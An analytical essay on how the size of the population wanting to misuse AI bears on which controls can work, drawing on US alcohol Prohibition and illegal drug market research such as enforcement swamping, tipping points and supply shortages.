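# How the number of people who want to misuse AI affects which controls can work

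## The claim and the quantities it depends on

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, or to get something that the law or the system's developer forbids. Developers and governments try to limit it by training models to refuse certain requests, closing the accounts of people who persist, withholding a model's files from the public, criminalising particular uses, and ordering websites to remove the results. All of these are controls, meaning measures intended to reduce how often people obtain a forbidden outcome.

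Governments have much longer experience banning other things, such as alcohol, drugs, gambling, fireworks, horse meat and unpasteurised milk. Some of these bans have held with hardly any policing, while others have produced large illegal markets. One explanation is that controls tend to succeed when few people want what they forbid and to fail when millions do.

The fullest statement of the idea comes from drug policy. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, argue that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at suppressing an existing one. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, use simple models of deterrence to reach a similar conclusion, that resources spent before an illicit market has grown do more than the same resources spent later. Both arguments are largely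 deductive. Caulkins and Reuter concede that there is almost no good direct evidence on whether enforcement restrains an emerging market.

### Whom to count

The claim depends on the size of the motivated population, meaning the people who would try to obtain a forbidden outcome in a given period if they thought they could. The last condition matters because a ban that works discourages people from trying, which makes this population hard to count. Ten arrests a year might mean that ten people wanted the outcome, or that a hundred thousand did and nearly all of them thought it hopeless.

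The capable population is the people who could bring the outcome about if they tried, whether or not they want to. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separates ability from willingness to try in a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti calculates a capable population by multiplying the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money by the share who could do the laboratory work and the share who could carry out the plan without being stopped. Righetti then multiplies the result by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. An AI system that teaches laboratory skills enlarges the capable population but may not change the share who would try. Righetti allows that AI could also raise that share, for instance by bringing the idea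 to more people's attention.

A product's users are also a different group from the people motivated to get around a control on it. The United States bans the sale of walk-behind rotary mowers that lack a switch to stop the blade when the operator lets go. Millions of people mow lawns, but the motivated population is close to zero because hardly anyone specifically wants a mower without the switch. No black market in the old kind has undermined the ban. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, uses this case to argue against the belief that prohibitions almost always fail, and points out that a safer legal version of a product draws demand away from the banned one. The number of people who use an AI system would be a similarly misleading estimate of how many want to misuse it.

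The size of the motivated population also depends on how much trouble an attempt involves. Friction is any added effort, cost, delay or risk that discourages an attempt without making it impossible. Latent demand is demand that appears only when friction falls. American sports betting suggests how large latent demand can be. A legal bet used to require a trip to a casino or racetrack. The Supreme Court struck down the federal ban in 2018, and phone apps made betting possible at any hour. Caulkins now puts the industry's revenue at more than $11 billion a year across 40 states. Some of those bettors presumably came over from illegal bookmakers, but others had never found betting worth the trouble. A count of illegal bettors in 2017 would have missed this second group, and including them now would overstate how many people were trying to get around the old ban.

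### From attempts to successes

A short formula connects these quantities:

**expected successes = people who try × share not blocked × chance of success**

Blocking covers anything that ends an attempt, such as a refusal, a closed account or an arrest. The chance of success accounts for whatever can still go wrong after a person gets past the control. Friction mostly affects how many people try, since it discourages some of those who are motivated.

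Suppose a control stops 99% of attempts and each person tries once a year. If 10 people try, one attempt gets through every ten years. If 10 million try, 100,000 get through every year. If one in ten of the attempts that get through succeeds, the small group succeeds once a century and the large group succeeds 10,000 times a year.

Whether a control works depends on the number of tolerable failures, which is how many successful misuses it may let through and still count as working. That number depends on how much harm one success does. If the 10 people want to start an epidemic, one success a century may be far too many. If the 10 million want to set off banned firecrackers, a control that prevents 99% of attempts does about as well as any law. The arithmetic leaves out this harm, so it doesn't show that the control works on the small group and fails on the large one.

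Rearranging the formula gives the share of attempts that a control has to stop. The figures below are invented and still assume a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Forbidden act | People who try each year | Tolerable failures each year | Share of attempts the control must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Catastrophic | 10 million | 0.001 | 99.9999999% |
| Minor | 10 | 50,000 | none |
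| Minor | 10 million | 50,000 | 95% |

A control that stops 99% of attempts is more than good enough against ten million petty offenders, but not against ten people trying to cause a catastrophe, where it permits ten times the tolerable number of failures. The number of people still matters a great deal within each kind of harm, as the two catastrophic rows show. Comparing numbers across kinds of harm requires stating how much harm a failure does.

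Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a more detailed version of this calculation for a company that runs an AI assistant. The company sets a threshold, T, for the harm it will accept, which might be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. Dividing T by the expected damage of one success gives the tolerable failures. The risk itself is

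*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* is the expected damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance that a person who spends time *t* on the attempt will succeed, and *f(t)* describes how long different people are willing to keep going. The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient people alike.

In this model, safeguards delay misusers. Hired testers try to get forbidden answers out of the assistant, and the company measures how long each answer takes them. It adds that time to what a misuser would have needed anyway. Suppose a project takes four weeks with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add six. Everyone who would have given up between the fourth week and the tenth now fails, while anyone prepared to spend a year on it still succeeds, but later. The safeguards' value therefore depends on how patience varies among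 people who want to misuse the assistant, which testers cannot measure.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. One of its simplifications directly affects the claim about numbers. The model holds *a* fixed, so the assistant can make attempts quicker or slower but cannot lead anyone new to try. That may be reasonable for mass killing, which probably few people would attempt just because it became easier. It would be a poor assumption for kinds of misuse that many people would attempt if they were easier.

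### Why a large group might be harder to control

So far we have assumed that the control stops the same share of attempts however many people try, so ten times as many attempts give ten times as many successes. But the claim implies that this share falls as the group grows. If ten times as many people try and the share getting through rises from 1% to 5%, successes go up fiftyfold. Writers on prohibition give three reasons to expect something like this.

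A large group dilutes enforcement. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates this with a classroom. In a quiet class, the teacher can give her full attention to the one boy who throws a spitball, and the other children learn from what happens to him. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the spitball goes unpunished and the children learn that they can get away with throwing one. Each offender makes it a little safer for the next one to offend, an effect that drug researchers call enforcement swamping.

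A large group also supports many suppliers and substitutes. Caulkins and Reuter observe that when a drug is rare, buyers and sellers have trouble finding one another. When it is common, buyers know several sellers and the distribution network has spare links, so removing one dealer cuts off almost nobody and trade moves elsewhere (displacement). A substitute can also help a ban, as with the safer mower, provided it isn't itself something the authorities want to prevent.

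The remaining reason is political. People who want a forbidden thing also vote and serve on juries, and when there are enough of them they can withdraw their consent to the ban. Caulkins judges that the median American voter prefers legal alcohol, and probably legal cannabis, even though legalisation increases use and some related problems. A small group that cares a lot can apparently also get a law changed if few others care about keeping it. Unpasteurised milk has never had anything like alcohol's following, yet the number of US states allowing some legal access to it rose from 32 in 2004 to 43 in 2017.

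Software adds a complication that older bans mostly lacked. Clymer and colleagues note that once a company releases an assistant, many more people start looking for ways around its safeguards. Many of them mean no harm, but they publish what they find, and a would-be attacker can copy it. The share of attempts that a safeguard stops may therefore depend on how many curious users the product has, even if very few people want to misuse it.

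### What else could explain the pattern

Factors other than the number of people who want to misuse AI could produce the same record of successes and failures. These factors often vary with that number, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The most obvious quantity is how motivated people are, because motivated people try more often. A control that stops 99% of attempts stops 99% of people only if each person tries once. Someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Among ten such people, about six would get through on average, compared with 0.1 among ten people who each try once. A ban might therefore work against millions of people who want something mildly but fail against a few thousand who want it badly.

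People differ in their ability to cause harm as well as their willingness. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models the release of a dangerous organism as a series of steps, each of which better-equipped actors are more likely to complete. A release would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. In this model, the number of weak actors therefore starts to matter when the task becomes easy, which is a reason to protect whatever steps remain.

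Choke points offer another explanation. A choke point is a supplier or service that most attempts must pass through and that a control can act on. For example, the US Congress stopped paying for inspections of horse slaughterhouses, which cannot operate legally without passing inspection. Federal law does not forbid eating horse meat, and the measure does not require policing diners. But few Americans want to eat horse, so the case fits the claim about numbers and the claim about choke points equally well.

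Harm per act determines how many failures are tolerable, as the table shows, and affects how much effort a society will put into prevention. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that the case for restricting what an AI system can do is strongest when the potential harm is especially large, when other measures are not enough on their own, or when the restriction can target misusers. Otherwise they prefer intervening later, by limiting the spread of harmful material or punishing the people responsible, because restricting a capability also takes it away from legitimate users. If severe harms attract stricter controls, and few people want to cause severe harm, then controls will look more successful against small groups partly because those controls are stricter.

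The historical record is also biased toward bans that failed. Caulkins and Reuter point out that markets which stay small attract neither public attention nor good measurement, so a ban that prevented a mass market leaves little evidence that it worked. Famous failures such as alcohol and cannabis dominate the literature. The reasoning can also be circular, because an observer who sees a ban holding may conclude that few people wanted what was banned, and then count the ban as support for the claim. A fair test needs an estimate of the motivated population that is independent of the control's results. This could come from consumption before the ban, behaviour in places without a ban, or surveys.

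Three kinds of AI misuse differ in how many people want to attempt them and in several of these other factors. Very few people appear to want help with biological weapons, but a single success could kill so many that controls can almost never be allowed to fail. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated nude or sexual images of real people, appeal to a much larger group, take little skill to make, and harm a particular person each time. People also seek assistants without safeguards, either by tricking a company's model or by using a downloadable model that someone has altered. Their purposes vary widely and many are harmless, so the harm from one success depends on what the user does with the assistant, and can be none.

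## Alcohol Prohibition in the United States, 1920–1933

The best-known attempt to forbid something that millions of people wanted is national alcohol prohibition in the United States, which began in January 1920 and ended in December 1933. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, call its failure a maxim of popular culture. People who say that Prohibition failed can mean that Americans went on drinking, that they drank no less than before, or that they stopped supporting the ban. Americans certainly went on drinking, and they did eventually stop supporting the ban. Most of the evidence suggests that they drank less than before, though this is harder to establish because nobody recorded illegal sales.

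### What the law covered and who enforced it

The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited making, transporting, selling, importing and exporting intoxicating liquor, but not drinking it. Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the amendment. The act counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating, which surprised brewers who had expected to keep selling weaker beer. The law also had exemptions, all of which became ways around the ban. People could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests. Doctors could prescribe it, clergy could obtain sacramental wine, factories could make industrial alcohol, and growers could sell grape concentrate, which customers diluted and fermented.

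Nobody counted the country's drinkers just before Prohibition. In *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a 2006 essay reprinted in Skeptic, the historian Jack Blocker thinks they were possibly a majority of Americans. In 1939, six years after repeal, 42% of people told pollsters they never drank. If the same share abstained in 1920, when the country had about 60 million adults, about 35 million of them would have been drinkers. The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed to study enforcement, reported in 1931 that the federal prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930. With an estimated 35 million drinkers, there was one staff member for about every 23,000 of them in 1920.

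That ratio overstates the mismatch, since agents pursued sellers rather than drinkers and were supposed to have help from state police, customs officers and the Coast Guard. But many states left the work to the federal government, and the Commission found that the federal services cooperated badly. Turnover in the prohibition service's enforcement jobs averaged about 40% a year, and by mid-1930 the service had dismissed about one in eleven of the people it had ever appointed, for offences that included bribery, extortion and theft.

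The ban nevertheless destroyed the legal industry. According to Blocker, the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later, while the number of distilleries fell by 85% and wholesalers by 96%. The government could have controlled the supply of alcohol through these businesses, and closing them shifted production to places that were much harder to police. *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) describes tens of thousands of people running small stills in sheds, basements and attics, while others brought liquor from Canada in station wagons and lobster boats. Smugglers and distillers preferred spirits, which contain up to 15 times as much alcohol per gallon as beer, are easier to hide and do not spoil.

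Levine and Reinarman's figures show the result in gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over. The figures for 1925 and 1930 are estimates.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Beer accounts for all of the fall in drinking. Prohibition worked much better against beer, which required large tanks and trucks, than against drinks that people could make in a basement. The number of willing drinkers alone cannot explain that difference, because there was mass demand for every kind of alcohol.

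### Estimating drinking without sales records

Tax records show roughly how much alcohol Americans bought before and after Prohibition. For the years between, economists rely on proxies, statistics that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver. They measure how closely a proxy tracked consumption when alcohol was legal, then use that relationship to infer consumption during Prohibition.

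*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) used mortality, mental health and crime statistics to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over several years to 60–70%. Prohibition may not have caused all of the initial fall. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* points to the severe recession of 1920–21, after which more people could afford illegal liquor.

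The proxies can also mislead. Police might have arrested more drunks because of the ban, or fewer in order to suggest that it was working. Deaths from alcohol poisoning could rise because bootleg liquor was more toxic, even if people drank less of it. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, so the death rate reflects past habits as well as present ones and reveals little about moderate drinkers. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, allow for the delay with a model that, in simplified form, is

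*c(t) = θP(t) + ρc(t − 1) + other factors*

where *c(t)* is the cirrhosis death rate in year *t*, *P(t)* is 1 during Prohibition and 0 otherwise, *θ* is the ban's immediate effect, and *ρ* is the share of one year's rate that carries over into the next. With data running to 1997, they put *ρ* at about 0.88. At that value, only 12% of the ban's eventual effect would appear in the first year, and half of it would take more than five years.

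The estimated effect of Prohibition on cirrhosis deaths also depends on the baseline year. Dills and Miron point out that the death rate began falling in 1908 and had almost reached its 1920s level by 1919, before the amendment took effect. Earlier writers concluded that Prohibition had nearly halved cirrhosis deaths because they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925. Many states had passed their own bans before the amendment, but the steepest declines in that period came in states that had not. Wartime limits on brewing and distilling, a drop in immigration and the influenza epidemic of 1918 may have contributed to the early decline. The epidemic probably killed some people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

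Dills and Miron simulated what the cirrhosis death rate would have been from 1920 without national Prohibition. They concluded that Prohibition reduced the rate by 10–20%, although different versions of the model gave results ranging from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase. Drinking would have fallen by more, because they estimate that a 1% change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4–0.7%. On those figures, a 10–20% fall in deaths implies that drinking fell by 14–43%. That range includes the 30–40% reduction that Miron and Zwiebel found for the later years of Prohibition, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

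Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was more sceptical and concluded that the ban had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. Miron suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers may have charged little more than legal sellers because they avoided taxes and regulation. The data gave some support to the last explanation. Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, cites price increases of 270% for spirits and more than 700% for beer, but Dills and Miron object that these figures ignore general inflation of about 75% and that some drinks became cheaper.

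In a later paper with the same title as Miron's, Dills, Jacobson and Miron looked at arrests for drunkenness in up to 599 cities. They used two sets of police figures, one from an organisation that supported Prohibition and one from an organisation that opposed it. In both sets, the ban appeared to reduce arrests by 20–30% in 1920–22 and to have almost no effect in 1923–25, the last years covered. Miron wrote or co-wrote all four of these papers, so they are weaker evidence than four independent studies would be.

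Historians who think Prohibition cut drinking give more weight to how much people drank after repeal. Blocker notes that legal consumption just after repeal was 1.2 gallons of alcohol per person of drinking age, less than half the pre-war peak of 2.6. It did not pass that peak until the early 1970s. He argues that a generation learned to drink less under the ban. The Depression must explain some of the low consumption just after repeal, but it cannot explain why consumption stayed below the old peak through the prosperous 1950s.

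Prohibition appears to have reduced drinking in its first few years and may well have done so for the rest of the period. Americans drank less in the late 1920s than before the First World War, but it is uncertain how much of that fall Prohibition caused, because some of it came before 1920.

### How the ban lost public consent

Widespread drinking did not immediately turn voters against Prohibition. The Wickersham Commission described drinking in homes, clubs and hotels, including at parties given by people "of high standing and respectability", yet most of its members opposed repeal. Many of the ban's supporters drank too. As Blocker explains, they wanted to restrain other people's drinking, and weak enforcement may have suited them because they could vote for the ban and still drink. In 1928, more than eight years into Prohibition, Hoover defended it and won the presidency against an opponent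 who wanted to end it.

*The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) explains the change of mind as learning. In its model, city residents have moral views about alcohol, which change slowly, and beliefs about how much crime the ban will cause, which can change quickly. Both affect how much enforcement they vote for. Enforcement affects the number of murders, residents revise their beliefs when they see the homicide rate, and the city then adjusts its policing. García-Jimeno fitted the model to data on police enforcement, crime and alcohol laws in American cities. The results attribute a 15% increase in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. As voters learned of this effect, cities relaxed their policing, and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size.

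García-Jimeno's 2011 draft adds that people began very optimistic about the ban, even where they disagreed about the morality of drinking. Cities that were less favourable to Prohibition had larger increases in crime and larger changes in public opinion. In a simulation where voters began less optimistic, they chose weaker enforcement from the start, which produced less crime but slowed the change in opinion.

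Enforcement can weaken because there are too many offenders to pursue (enforcement swamping) or because voters stop supporting the ban and reduce the effort to enforce it (loss of consent). Either way, an individual bootlegger is less likely to be punished. The federal government nearly doubled its enforcement staff during the 1920s, but it could not make up for states and cities that were reluctant to enforce the ban. The number of drinkers affects consent because it determines the size of the illegal market. A ban on something few people wanted would presumably give criminals much less to fight over and voters less reason to reconsider.

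Open violation of Prohibition also worried people who had supported it. According to Levine and Reinarman, many large employers had expected the ban to make workers more disciplined, but came to fear that mass lawbreaking was undermining respect for all law, including the laws that protected their property. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a prominent supporter, changed his mind partly because he believed that drinking had increased. He was probably wrong, but speakeasies were easier to see than people who didn't drink. Workers resented that wealthy people could buy pure liquor while everyone else risked being poisoned.

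Blocker attributes repeal mainly to the Depression. Supporters of repeal promised jobs and tax revenue, and these arguments succeeded in 1932, whereas complaints about crime and federal power had failed four years earlier. Levine and Reinarman also consider the Depression crucial, though they think repeal would have come eventually without it. Hoover's victory in 1928 is hard to reconcile with an explanation of repeal based entirely on what people learned about crime, even allowing for the other issues in that election. It seems more likely that the experience of Prohibition weakened support for it and that the Depression determined when it ended.

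### What a partial reduction was worth

Prohibitionists had promised to rid the country of alcohol and, with it, most poverty and crime. Meeting that standard required stopping almost all drinking, and millions of people kept drinking. But a public health measure can succeed without stopping everyone, because much of the harm from alcohol depends on how much people drink. Cutting consumption by a third would have done considerable good even if most drinkers had kept drinking.

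Naked Capitalism's *Legalise It*, a column by researchers who study the subject, attributes about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year to the end of Prohibition, possibly because some women drank more during pregnancy. Infant mortality rose by similar amounts in counties that allowed alcohol sales and in neighbouring counties that did not, which suggests that people crossed county lines to buy alcohol.

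However, the ban made the remaining drinking more dangerous. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that when cities allowed alcohol again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%. They link the fall to fewer poisonings from contaminated liquor. Prohibition's other harms included the additional homicides, a more than sixfold increase in the number of federal convicts from the years before 1914 to 1932, and the loss of nearly all tax revenue from alcohol.

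Whether Prohibition was worthwhile depends partly on what a milder policy could have achieved. Levine and Reinarman argue that regulation did about as well. After repeal, states limited who could sell alcohol, where and at what hours, and consumption in 1935 was no higher than in 1930. Sellers mostly obeyed because they could lose profitable licences, a threat the authorities had never been able to use against bootleggers. Australia cut its cirrhosis death rate by more than half between 1912 and 1933 without a national ban. The American comparison is less clear, because low incomes and habits formed under Prohibition probably also kept drinking down in the 1930s.

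## Illegal drug markets, small and large

National Prohibition outlawed a drug that already had a mass market, but laws against other drugs cover small markets as well as large ones. Cocaine and heroin have supported large illegal markets for decades, while LSD, mescaline and the sedative GHB have remained much rarer. Researchers who study these markets have developed an economic theory of how the number of people who want a drug affects which controls can work, and they can compare parts of it with data.

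### How enforcement raises prices

American drug enforcement mostly targets sellers. In 1986 Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman explained its effect with a theory they called "risks and prices". Dealers sell only if the price covers their expenses and compensates them for the risk of prison, much as deep-sea divers expect more pay than people who do similar work on land. In this theory, police reduce drug use mainly by making drugs expensive, since they cannot remove every dealer or shipment.

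Caulkins and Reuter divide the retail price of cocaine in 1990 into its components. The wholesale price in Colombia made up about 1%, compensation for the risk of prison 24%, and compensation for the risk of violence 33%. Smuggling a kilogram into Miami added roughly $13,500 to its price, although a courier company would have carried a kilogram of legal goods along the same route for less than $50.

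According to the theory, prices depend on enforcement intensity, which is enforcement effort divided by the number of offenders. Intensity varies widely between drugs. In 1997, American state prisons held about 27,000 people whose main offence involved cannabis, while surveys suggest that more than a million people sold it. On those figures, the average cannabis seller would work for about 40 years for each year in prison. Street sellers of cocaine and heroin spent about a fifth of their time in prison. The number of sellers explains only part of this gap, because courts also treat cannabis offences more leniently.

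Cocaine prices are harder to reconcile with the theory. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the drug cost only a quarter as much after adjusting for purity. Enforcement swamping may explain why prices fell in the early 1980s. The market was probably growing faster than the number of imprisoned sellers, so each seller may have faced less risk in 1985 than in 1981. But swamping cannot explain why prices kept falling after 1985, when each seller's risk was rising.

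Caulkins and Reuter answer that "risks and prices" describes a settled market, and the cocaine market of the 1980s was still developing. Full-time dealers on street corners replaced people who had supplied their friends in nightclubs, and larger operations may have brought down costs. Violence declined after the early 1990s, so dealers may also have needed less compensation for it. A statistical study by Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt suggests that prices would have fallen even further without tougher enforcement. These explanations are reasonable, but researchers offered them after the fact, and the theory is difficult to refute if it allows prices to fall while risk quintuples.

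In an established market, additional arrests seem to achieve little. Lehman's *Drug Policing in the 21st Century* (2024) uses Kuziemko and Levitt's results to estimate that a 1% increase in arrests raises prices by 0.2–0.33%. At that rate, raising prices by 10% would require 230,000–380,000 more arrests a year, on top of the 766,000 drug arrests made in 2022. A 10% price rise would reduce consumption by about 9% overall but by only 3–4% among regular users. Lehman warns that the studies of arrests and prices are weak, partly because they rely on disputed price data. Caulkins and Reuter also argue that a ban with modest enforcement keeps prices far above what they would be if drugs were legal, and that the United States could halve its roughly 500,000 drug prisoners without much effect on drug use.

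### Enforcement swamping and the tipping point

Suppose that a city's police can arrest 100 drug dealers a year, however many there are. Each dealer's risk of arrest is then 50% if the city has 200 dealers, but only 1% if it has 10,000, even though the police work equally hard in both cases.

Adding a profit and a penalty shows how this affects the size of the market. Suppose that each dealer regards an arrest as a loss of $100,000, including time in prison. With *N* dealers, the expected penalty for each is

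*$100,000 × 100 / N*

Dealers also compete for customers, so each earns less as others join. Suppose that with *N* dealers, each earns *$21,000 − $2N* a year more than they would in legal work, before allowing for arrests. People start dealing when this gain exceeds the expected penalty and stop when it is smaller.

| Dealers | Risk of arrest | Profit before arrests | Expected penalty | What happens next |
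|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | $20,600 | $50,000 | Dealers leave |
| 500 | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | Could go either way |
| 2,000 | 5% | $17,000 | $5,000 | Dealers join |
| 10,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Market is stable |
| 12,000 | 0.8% | −$3,000 | $833 | Dealers leave |

The same city with the same police force can therefore stay at almost no dealers or at 10,000. The tipping point is 500. Below that, each dealer who leaves makes dealing riskier for those who remain, until the market disappears. Above it, each new dealer makes dealing safer, and the market grows until competition has used up the profit.

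The example also shows why extra enforcement does so little in a large market. If the police double their arrests to 200 a year, the stable number of dealers falls only from 10,000 to about 9,400. To make the large market collapse, they would need to make just over 550 arrests a year until fewer than 500 dealers remained. After that, 100 arrests a year would again be enough.

These figures are invented, but most published models of drug markets have a similar shape. Caulkins and Reuter report that the tipping point is usually much closer to the small market than to the large one. Once drug use reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level, it tends to keep growing. A market may pass that point before officials recognise the problem.

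Swamping depends on police effort growing more slowly than the number of offenders, and on offenders noticing that their risk has changed. These assumptions often hold only in part. Drug dealers may take a long time to notice, since few see enough arrests to estimate their risk and most keep making money until they are caught.

Police can also overcome swamping by concentrating their effort. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, imagines 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 fine. One officer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3, so nobody has a reason to pay for parking. But if drivers know that the officer always starts with the cars at the front, they begin to avoid the first 100 occupied spaces, where a fine is now certain. The officer can then ticket cars further back, until the threat covers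 the whole car park, without more officers. Kulick and colleagues also find that targeted enforcement is more efficient than unfocused enforcement in their models of the illegal tobacco trade.

Concentrated policing has had some success against drug markets, although mostly in changing how people deal. Caulkins and Reuter cite several crackdowns that ended open selling on the street. Dealers could continue more discreetly, for instance by arranging sales over the phone, and the market could still support roughly the same amount of drug use.

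### When to enforce hard and when to accommodate

If small and large markets respond differently, the best policy should change as a market grows. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control*, Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger (2001) use a model based on data from the American cocaine epidemic to calculate how a government should divide its spending between enforcement and treatment over the course of an epidemic. Enforcement raises the price of the drug, as a tax would. The higher price discourages people from starting, encourages users to quit and reduces how much the rest consume. Treatment helps some heavy users stop. In the data behind the model, one admission cost $1,700–2,000 and gave a patient a 13% chance of ending heavy use.

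The best policy depends on how the drug spreads and when the government acts. If current users draw in new ones and control begins early, the government should spend very heavily on both enforcement and treatment to end the epidemic. Otherwise, it should try only to slow the epidemic. At first it should spend mainly on enforcement, which raises prices and so immediately discourages people from starting. As the number of users grows, it should spend more on both, with a growing share going to treatment. If fewer people later start using the drug, enforcement's share should fall further.

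*Drug War Strategy* (2001), a summary of this research by INFORMS, a professional society for operations researchers, describes a political obstacle to early action. Officials need a great deal of money while the problem still looks minor, and if they succeed, they may get no credit for preventing an epidemic the public never saw. They would also have to guess which new drugs would spread, because responding with full force to every one would mean spending heavily on many that would have faded anyway. Officials cannot use a model based on cocaine, which did spread, to estimate how often new drugs fade on their own.

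Caulkins and Reuter recommend accommodation for a market that is already large, meaning enough enforcement to keep dealing discreet and prices fairly high. They found very few countries that had reduced a mass market to a small one. China suppressed opium use in the 1950s, and an armed movement in Myanmar drastically cut opium production between 1998 and 2007. Both campaigns relied on coercion that a democracy would not permit.

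The American markets for cocaine and heroin also shrank between 1900 and 1930, but Caulkins and Reuter are unsure whether to count this as a similar success. These drugs had been legal, and some users may have been unwilling to buy from criminals. If so, the motivated population was smaller than the number of people who used the drugs before the ban.

### Why small markets may be easier to suppress

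Swamping concerns the risk each dealer faces. Caulkins and Reuter give three other reasons why the same enforcement effort might achieve more against a small or emerging market.

Arrests may raise dealers' costs more when a market is young. An established market has a denser network of buyers and sellers, and a steady supply of former dealers leaving prison. Many of these former dealers struggle to find legal work and return to the trade, where they can replace the people the police have just arrested.

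A rapidly growing market may also be short of people who know how to supply it. Almost anyone can sell drugs to friends, but smuggling and wholesale dealing require contacts and practical knowledge that people usually gain by working with an existing dealer. The number of users can therefore grow faster than the capacity to supply them. If users double every year while capacity doubles every two years, then after four years there are 16 times as many users but only four times as much capacity. Arresting a smuggler at that stage directly limits how many people can get the drug, whereas in an established market the remaining smugglers would carry more.

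Early in a drug epidemic, preventing one person from starting may prevent several others from starting, because users introduce the drug to their friends. A price rise may also have more effect at this stage, because new and occasional users make up more of the market and can give up the drug more easily than people who depend on it.

The shortage of smugglers and the spread of drug use between friends both depend on a market's growth rather than its size. They are reasons for police to act quickly against a small market that is expanding, but not against one that has stayed small for years. Police might still be able to restrain a fairly large market if demand is growing faster than supply.

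These arguments remain largely untested. PCP, GHB, ketamine, LSD and mescaline may have stayed relatively rare because of policing, or because fewer people liked them. Caulkins and Reuter find a more suggestive case in Missouri, where methamphetamine was uncommon in the mid-1990s, when it was already popular on the West Coast, but widely used by 2010. Tastes in Missouri probably had not changed, and legal products usually spread across the country much faster, so enforcement may have delayed the drug's spread by a decade or more. But knowledge of how to make and distribute it might have spread slowly even without enforcement.

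### What happens when supply is cut

Sudden shortages offer a better test, because supply changes within months while the number of people who want the drug stays about the same. They are still much weaker evidence than an experiment. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) explains that governments do not assign enforcement at random and that other things change at the same time, so a price rise after a police operation may have another cause.

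Caulkins and Reuter find no clear case in which police created a shortage by arresting large numbers of dealers at once. About a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, which implies around 3,300 sellers in a metropolitan area of a million people. A large crackdown might arrest a few hundred of them. Most known shortages began higher up the supply chain, where there were fewer people to stop or where producers all depended on the same material or method.

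Methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude, is the clearest example of a lasting success. Americans used it widely around 1980, and a few legitimate factories abroad made the powder for much of the illegal supply. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) persuaded foreign governments to restrict production and exports, and Congress ended the drug's legal medical use in 1984. Methaqualone almost disappeared from the American market and has not returned in the four decades since. Yet illegal laboratories continued to supply South Africa, where the drug remained popular as Mandrax, so criminals could clearly make it without the factories. Americans who wanted a sedative could use other drugs, which probably gave criminals less reason to rebuild the supply.

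LSD also had few producers. Caulkins and Reuter consider it credible that imprisoning several of them caused the American supply to dry up around 2001. However, the distribution network had already lost its main meeting places. Much of the drug had changed hands at concerts by the Grateful Dead, who stopped performing in 1995, and Phish, who stopped touring in 2000.

Controls on methamphetamine had much briefer effects. Producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two ingredients in cold medicines. A few large factories made these precursors (chemicals used to make a drug), but many wholesalers and shops sold them. American controls on the two chemicals coincided with a rise in the price of methamphetamine from $160 per pure gram in 1994 to $254 in 1995. The price fell to $178 by 1997, then rose to $256 in 1998 after further controls. Lehman cites a 2016 study which found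 that such increases disappeared within a year. Illegal producers found other sources of the chemicals, and many later adopted a recipe that required neither.

Even a short disruption can save lives, and hospital data suggest that fewer people overdosed while methamphetamine was scarce. But the comparison with methaqualone shows that having few factories does not guarantee a lasting effect. Methamphetamine producers had many customers and another way to make the drug.

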